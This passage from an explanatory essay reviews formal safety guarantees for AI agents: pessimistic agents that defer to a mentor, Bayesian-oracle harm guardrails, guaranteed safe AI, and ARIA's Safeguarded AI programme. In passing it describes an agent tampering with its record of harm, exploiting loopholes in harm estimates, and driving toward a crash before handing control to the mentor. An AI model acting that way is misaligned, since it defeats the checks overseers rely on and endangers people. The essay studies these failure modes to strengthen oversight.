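where w is the prior probability of the true model. The proof uses a trap model, which matches the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number c is the trap model's prior probability divided by w. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no data can change this ratio. As long as the trap model is among those the agent keeps, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

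The designer doesn't have to describe E. An earlier example had a shop whose model contained no variable for leaving enough stock for the hospital. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not be the first to cause a shortage there, even though nobody told it about the hospital. The theorem requires that:

- The true environment is in the class.
- The class also contains the trap model. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model within certain limits on computing time and memory. A program within similar limits must be able to tell from the agent's history and next action whether E happens.
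- Real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so the trap model's zero is worse than anything that really happens.

The necessary pessimism can be extreme. If the true model has a prior probability of 1% and the trap model is a thousandth as probable, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999. If letting the mentor act first provides enough data to raise the true model's probability to 90%, β can fall to about 0.99999. But c stays the same, and a given β protects only against events whose trap models are probable enough.

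This protection has several drawbacks. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent may also refuse to try a better wholesaler until the mentor has done so. The agent can be computed only for very simple classes of models. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers falls to zero, but nobody can say how long this takes. In a general environment, a single mistake can be irreversible, which rules out the usual bounds on how much an agent loses while learning.

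The agent is cautious about new events but not about repeating old ones. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads pays twice as much. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Unlike a quantilizer's bound, the theorem doesn't limit how much more often the agent does something than the mentor would. If the mentor has caused a harmful event once, the theorem no longer protects against it.

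In control terms, the pessimistic agent has a guarantee over the whole run, but it holds only with a probability that depends on the prior. The agent loses recursive feasibility in the usual sense. The mentor acts as the terminal controller, but the theorem doesn't require the mentor to be able to prevent a disaster. An agent could drive a car towards a wall until it was too late to brake and then hand over the wheel. The mentor would be driving when the car crashed, and the theorem would still hold. A designer could instead apply the theorem to the event of going too fast to stop, which the agent would then probably avoid if it had never happened before. The designer would need a separate trap model for that event and possibly a larger β.

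### Rejecting actions that might cause harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects a separate agent's action if any plausible theory of the world gives that action too high a probability of harm.

A theory counts as plausible if its current probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every more probable theory. Suppose the true theory has prior probability p, and α is less than δp. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

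```
true probability of harm  ≤  the highest probability of harm
                             under any plausible theory
```

at every step and for every action. The proof shows that the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δp, so the true theory probably stays in the plausible set throughout.

Suppose the shop's agent wants to place an unusually large order, and harm means leaving the hospital short. The guardrail has five theories about the wholesaler:

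| Theory | Current probability | Share of the total so far | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 0.29 | 0.5% |
| C | 10% | 0.11 | 20% |
| D | 4% | 0.04 | 60% |
| E | 1% | 0.01 | 2% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by probability, is 4.6%, so a guardrail that used this average and a threshold of 10% would allow the order. With α = 0.05, theories A, B and C are plausible and the bound is 20%, so the guardrail rejects the order. But if the true theory had a prior probability of 10%, this α guarantees that the bound holds with a probability of only about 50%. A 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.005, which makes all five theories plausible and raises the bound to 60%.

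Widening the class of theories has the same effect as widening a disturbance set. If the prior is spread evenly over a million theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00000005, so the guardrail has to account for theories that are much less probable. The designer also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true and therefore, unless the prior is even, without knowing that theory's prior probability p.

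Unlike the conformal margins of the previous section, the bound covers every action at once, so it is not weakened when an agent searches through thousands of actions for one that passes. This advantage depends on calculating the probabilities exactly.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent data, which needs no α. It multiplies each theory's current probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, and uses the theory with the highest product. After enough data, that theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it doesn't cover an agent whose choices affect what it sees next, because that agent's data are not independent.

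#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The average reward from each arm depends on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first. If any single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, so pursuing reward makes harm more likely, just as pursuing yield makes the tank more likely to overflow. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting.

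With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average chance of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee in this setting would require α below about 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

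Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10% per action. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%. As with other per-step chance constraints, the threshold has to be much lower for the whole run to be safe.

The guardrail keeps the chance constraint, but its guarantee now depends on a prior, and it loses recursive feasibility. In the experiment, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action, which is not an option for the shop.

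#### Open problems

The paper names six open problems:

- Limiting how often the guardrail rejects harmless actions. A mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help.
- Estimating the probabilities of theories efficiently, probably with neural networks.
- Finding the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough to check each action.
- Working with partial theories, since a full theory of the world would be too large.
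- Turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability.
- Allowing for errors in the estimates, including loopholes that the agent has learned to find.

The last problem brings back the optimizer's curse, which exact probabilities would have avoided.

An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when someone records it agree as long as the records are accurate, so the data fit both equally well. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay plausible until the first act of tampering. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can reject that act. As with the trap model, the cautious theory stays in the set because nothing has yet happened that could count against it.

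A later proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), applies a guardrail to an AI system that only makes predictions. The system withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with saying nothing. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A rise in the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7.) The paper also defines the remaining risk over the system's entire operation, which is closer to what an operator needs than a limit on each step.

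### What if the true model is missing?

Both theorems assume that the true model has a positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues use coin tosses to show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the coin is fair, but only two theories have a positive prior probability, one that it lands heads 60% of the time and the other that it lands heads 40% of the time. After 1,000 tosses with 516 heads, the first theory is more than 400,000 times as probable as the second. About a third of such runs have an imbalance between heads and tails at least this large, in one direction or the other. As the tosses continue, the probabilities never settle, and each theory is at times almost certain.

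If only the tails theory predicted harm, a guardrail could drop that theory after a run of heads and allow the action. The guardrail would then assign very high probability to a false theory, and more data would not fix this. In some other cases, the probabilities settle on the theory in the class that predicts the data best, but a theory that predicts everyday sales well can still be wrong about a rare disaster.

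Cohen and Hutter's answer is to use a class of models so broad that it would be strange for the true one to be missing, but no computer could run their agent. The models that a real agent can use will normally all be simplifications, so a designer who wants a class that a computer can handle has to accept that it probably leaves out the true model.

Robust MPC is less demanding here, because the tank's equation doesn't need to describe the leaking valve as long as the valve's effect stays between −1 and 1. A set of rough models could work the same way if it covered everything that might happen, even if none of the models was exact.

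### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build this idea into a general framework. A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

- A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Where feasible, it should overestimate the range of possible effects.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

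For the tank, the world model is the equation and its disturbance set, the specification is the 10 cm limit, and the verifier is the proof that a permitted plan always exists.

The framework ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Models audited by human experts rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in all possible worlds. A specification about real-world harm can't meet this standard, for the same reason that no order the shop could place is safe under every model.

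People are hard to model accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things each person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The list is a disturbance set for people, and it has the same weakness as the shop's range of 8 to 12 cases.

The model can also be wrong in ways that the proof doesn't cover. If it fails with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 90%. To keep the risk of failure below 1 in 10,000 over all 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 1 in 10 million. There is no obvious way to show that ε is that small for a model of a market.

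One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system could be dangerous only if it carried out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate models should be possible too. The tank with the mismatched pump casts doubt on this. Feedback brought the tank to its target but could not keep it from overflowing when the target was at the limit. Similarly, an AI system could carry out its plans with a model too inaccurate to prove that the system will do no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more convincingly, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

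The framework also resembles mild optimization in one respect: it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that no pressure to optimize it remains. Once a system meets a limit on the probability of harm, for example, it has no reason to reduce the risk further. It can still pursue its task as hard as possible within the limit, as the tube planner does. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be very accurate to withstand a strong optimizer.

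### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to build systems of this kind. The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" process. AI systems help experts write a mathematical model and a specification, which people then audit. Other AI systems train a controller and search for a proof that it meets the specification. A simple, verified program checks the proof before anyone deploys the controller.

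The thesis gives a sample specification:

```
Pr[ the AI controller harms someone who would not have been
    harmed if it had done nothing ]   <   10⁻⁴
```

The formula doesn't state a period. If the limit applied separately to each day, the risk over a year could reach 3.6%.

Doing nothing from the start always meets this specification, so at least one policy is permitted at first. But stopping later is different from never starting. If the shop's agent took over ordering from a manager and then stopped, customers would go without goods that the manager would have ordered. The system therefore needs a fallback that works from whatever state it has reached.

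The thesis describes one proposal in a footnote. Before each action, a verifier must confirm that a backup controller would very likely still be able to return the system to a safe region afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over, and the previous check has shown that it will very likely succeed. The proof is by induction, as for recursive feasibility, with the safe region as the terminal set. This proposal keeps more of robust MPC than the others in this section, but its guarantee is weaker because recovery need only be very likely, so small risks can add up from step to step. The guarantee also holds only if the world model is right.

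Dalrymple limited the first applications to problems where this is realistic. Experts should already understand the system and be able to measure it, and small changes in its starting conditions should not make it unpredictable. Electricity grids and supply chains were among the candidates. These criteria select problems that lack most of the difficulties of an open-ended world.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected. They would probably soon have the skills that the programme had planned to train into specialized models, so ARIA cancelled that training. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports that £18 million went from machine learning to tools for mathematical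 modelling and proof. The change also had a political reason. In its first thesis, the programme had hoped for international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, but timely agreement now looked less likely, so it turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The new thesis keeps the main technical ideas. Specifications can limit harm relative to doing nothing, and a certified system can combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup. The modelling language is meant to handle uncertainty both with and without known probabilities.

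ARIA gives speed and quick feedback as reasons for starting with software, and the leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Software also suits these methods because a program's behaviour follows from its code, so the true model is much more likely to be in the class. As evidence that this works, Ammann cites an earlier US military programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. But attackers have broken into some verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the economy, where the causes are often uncertain, the thesis suggests that verification may have to check for consistency rather than correctness.
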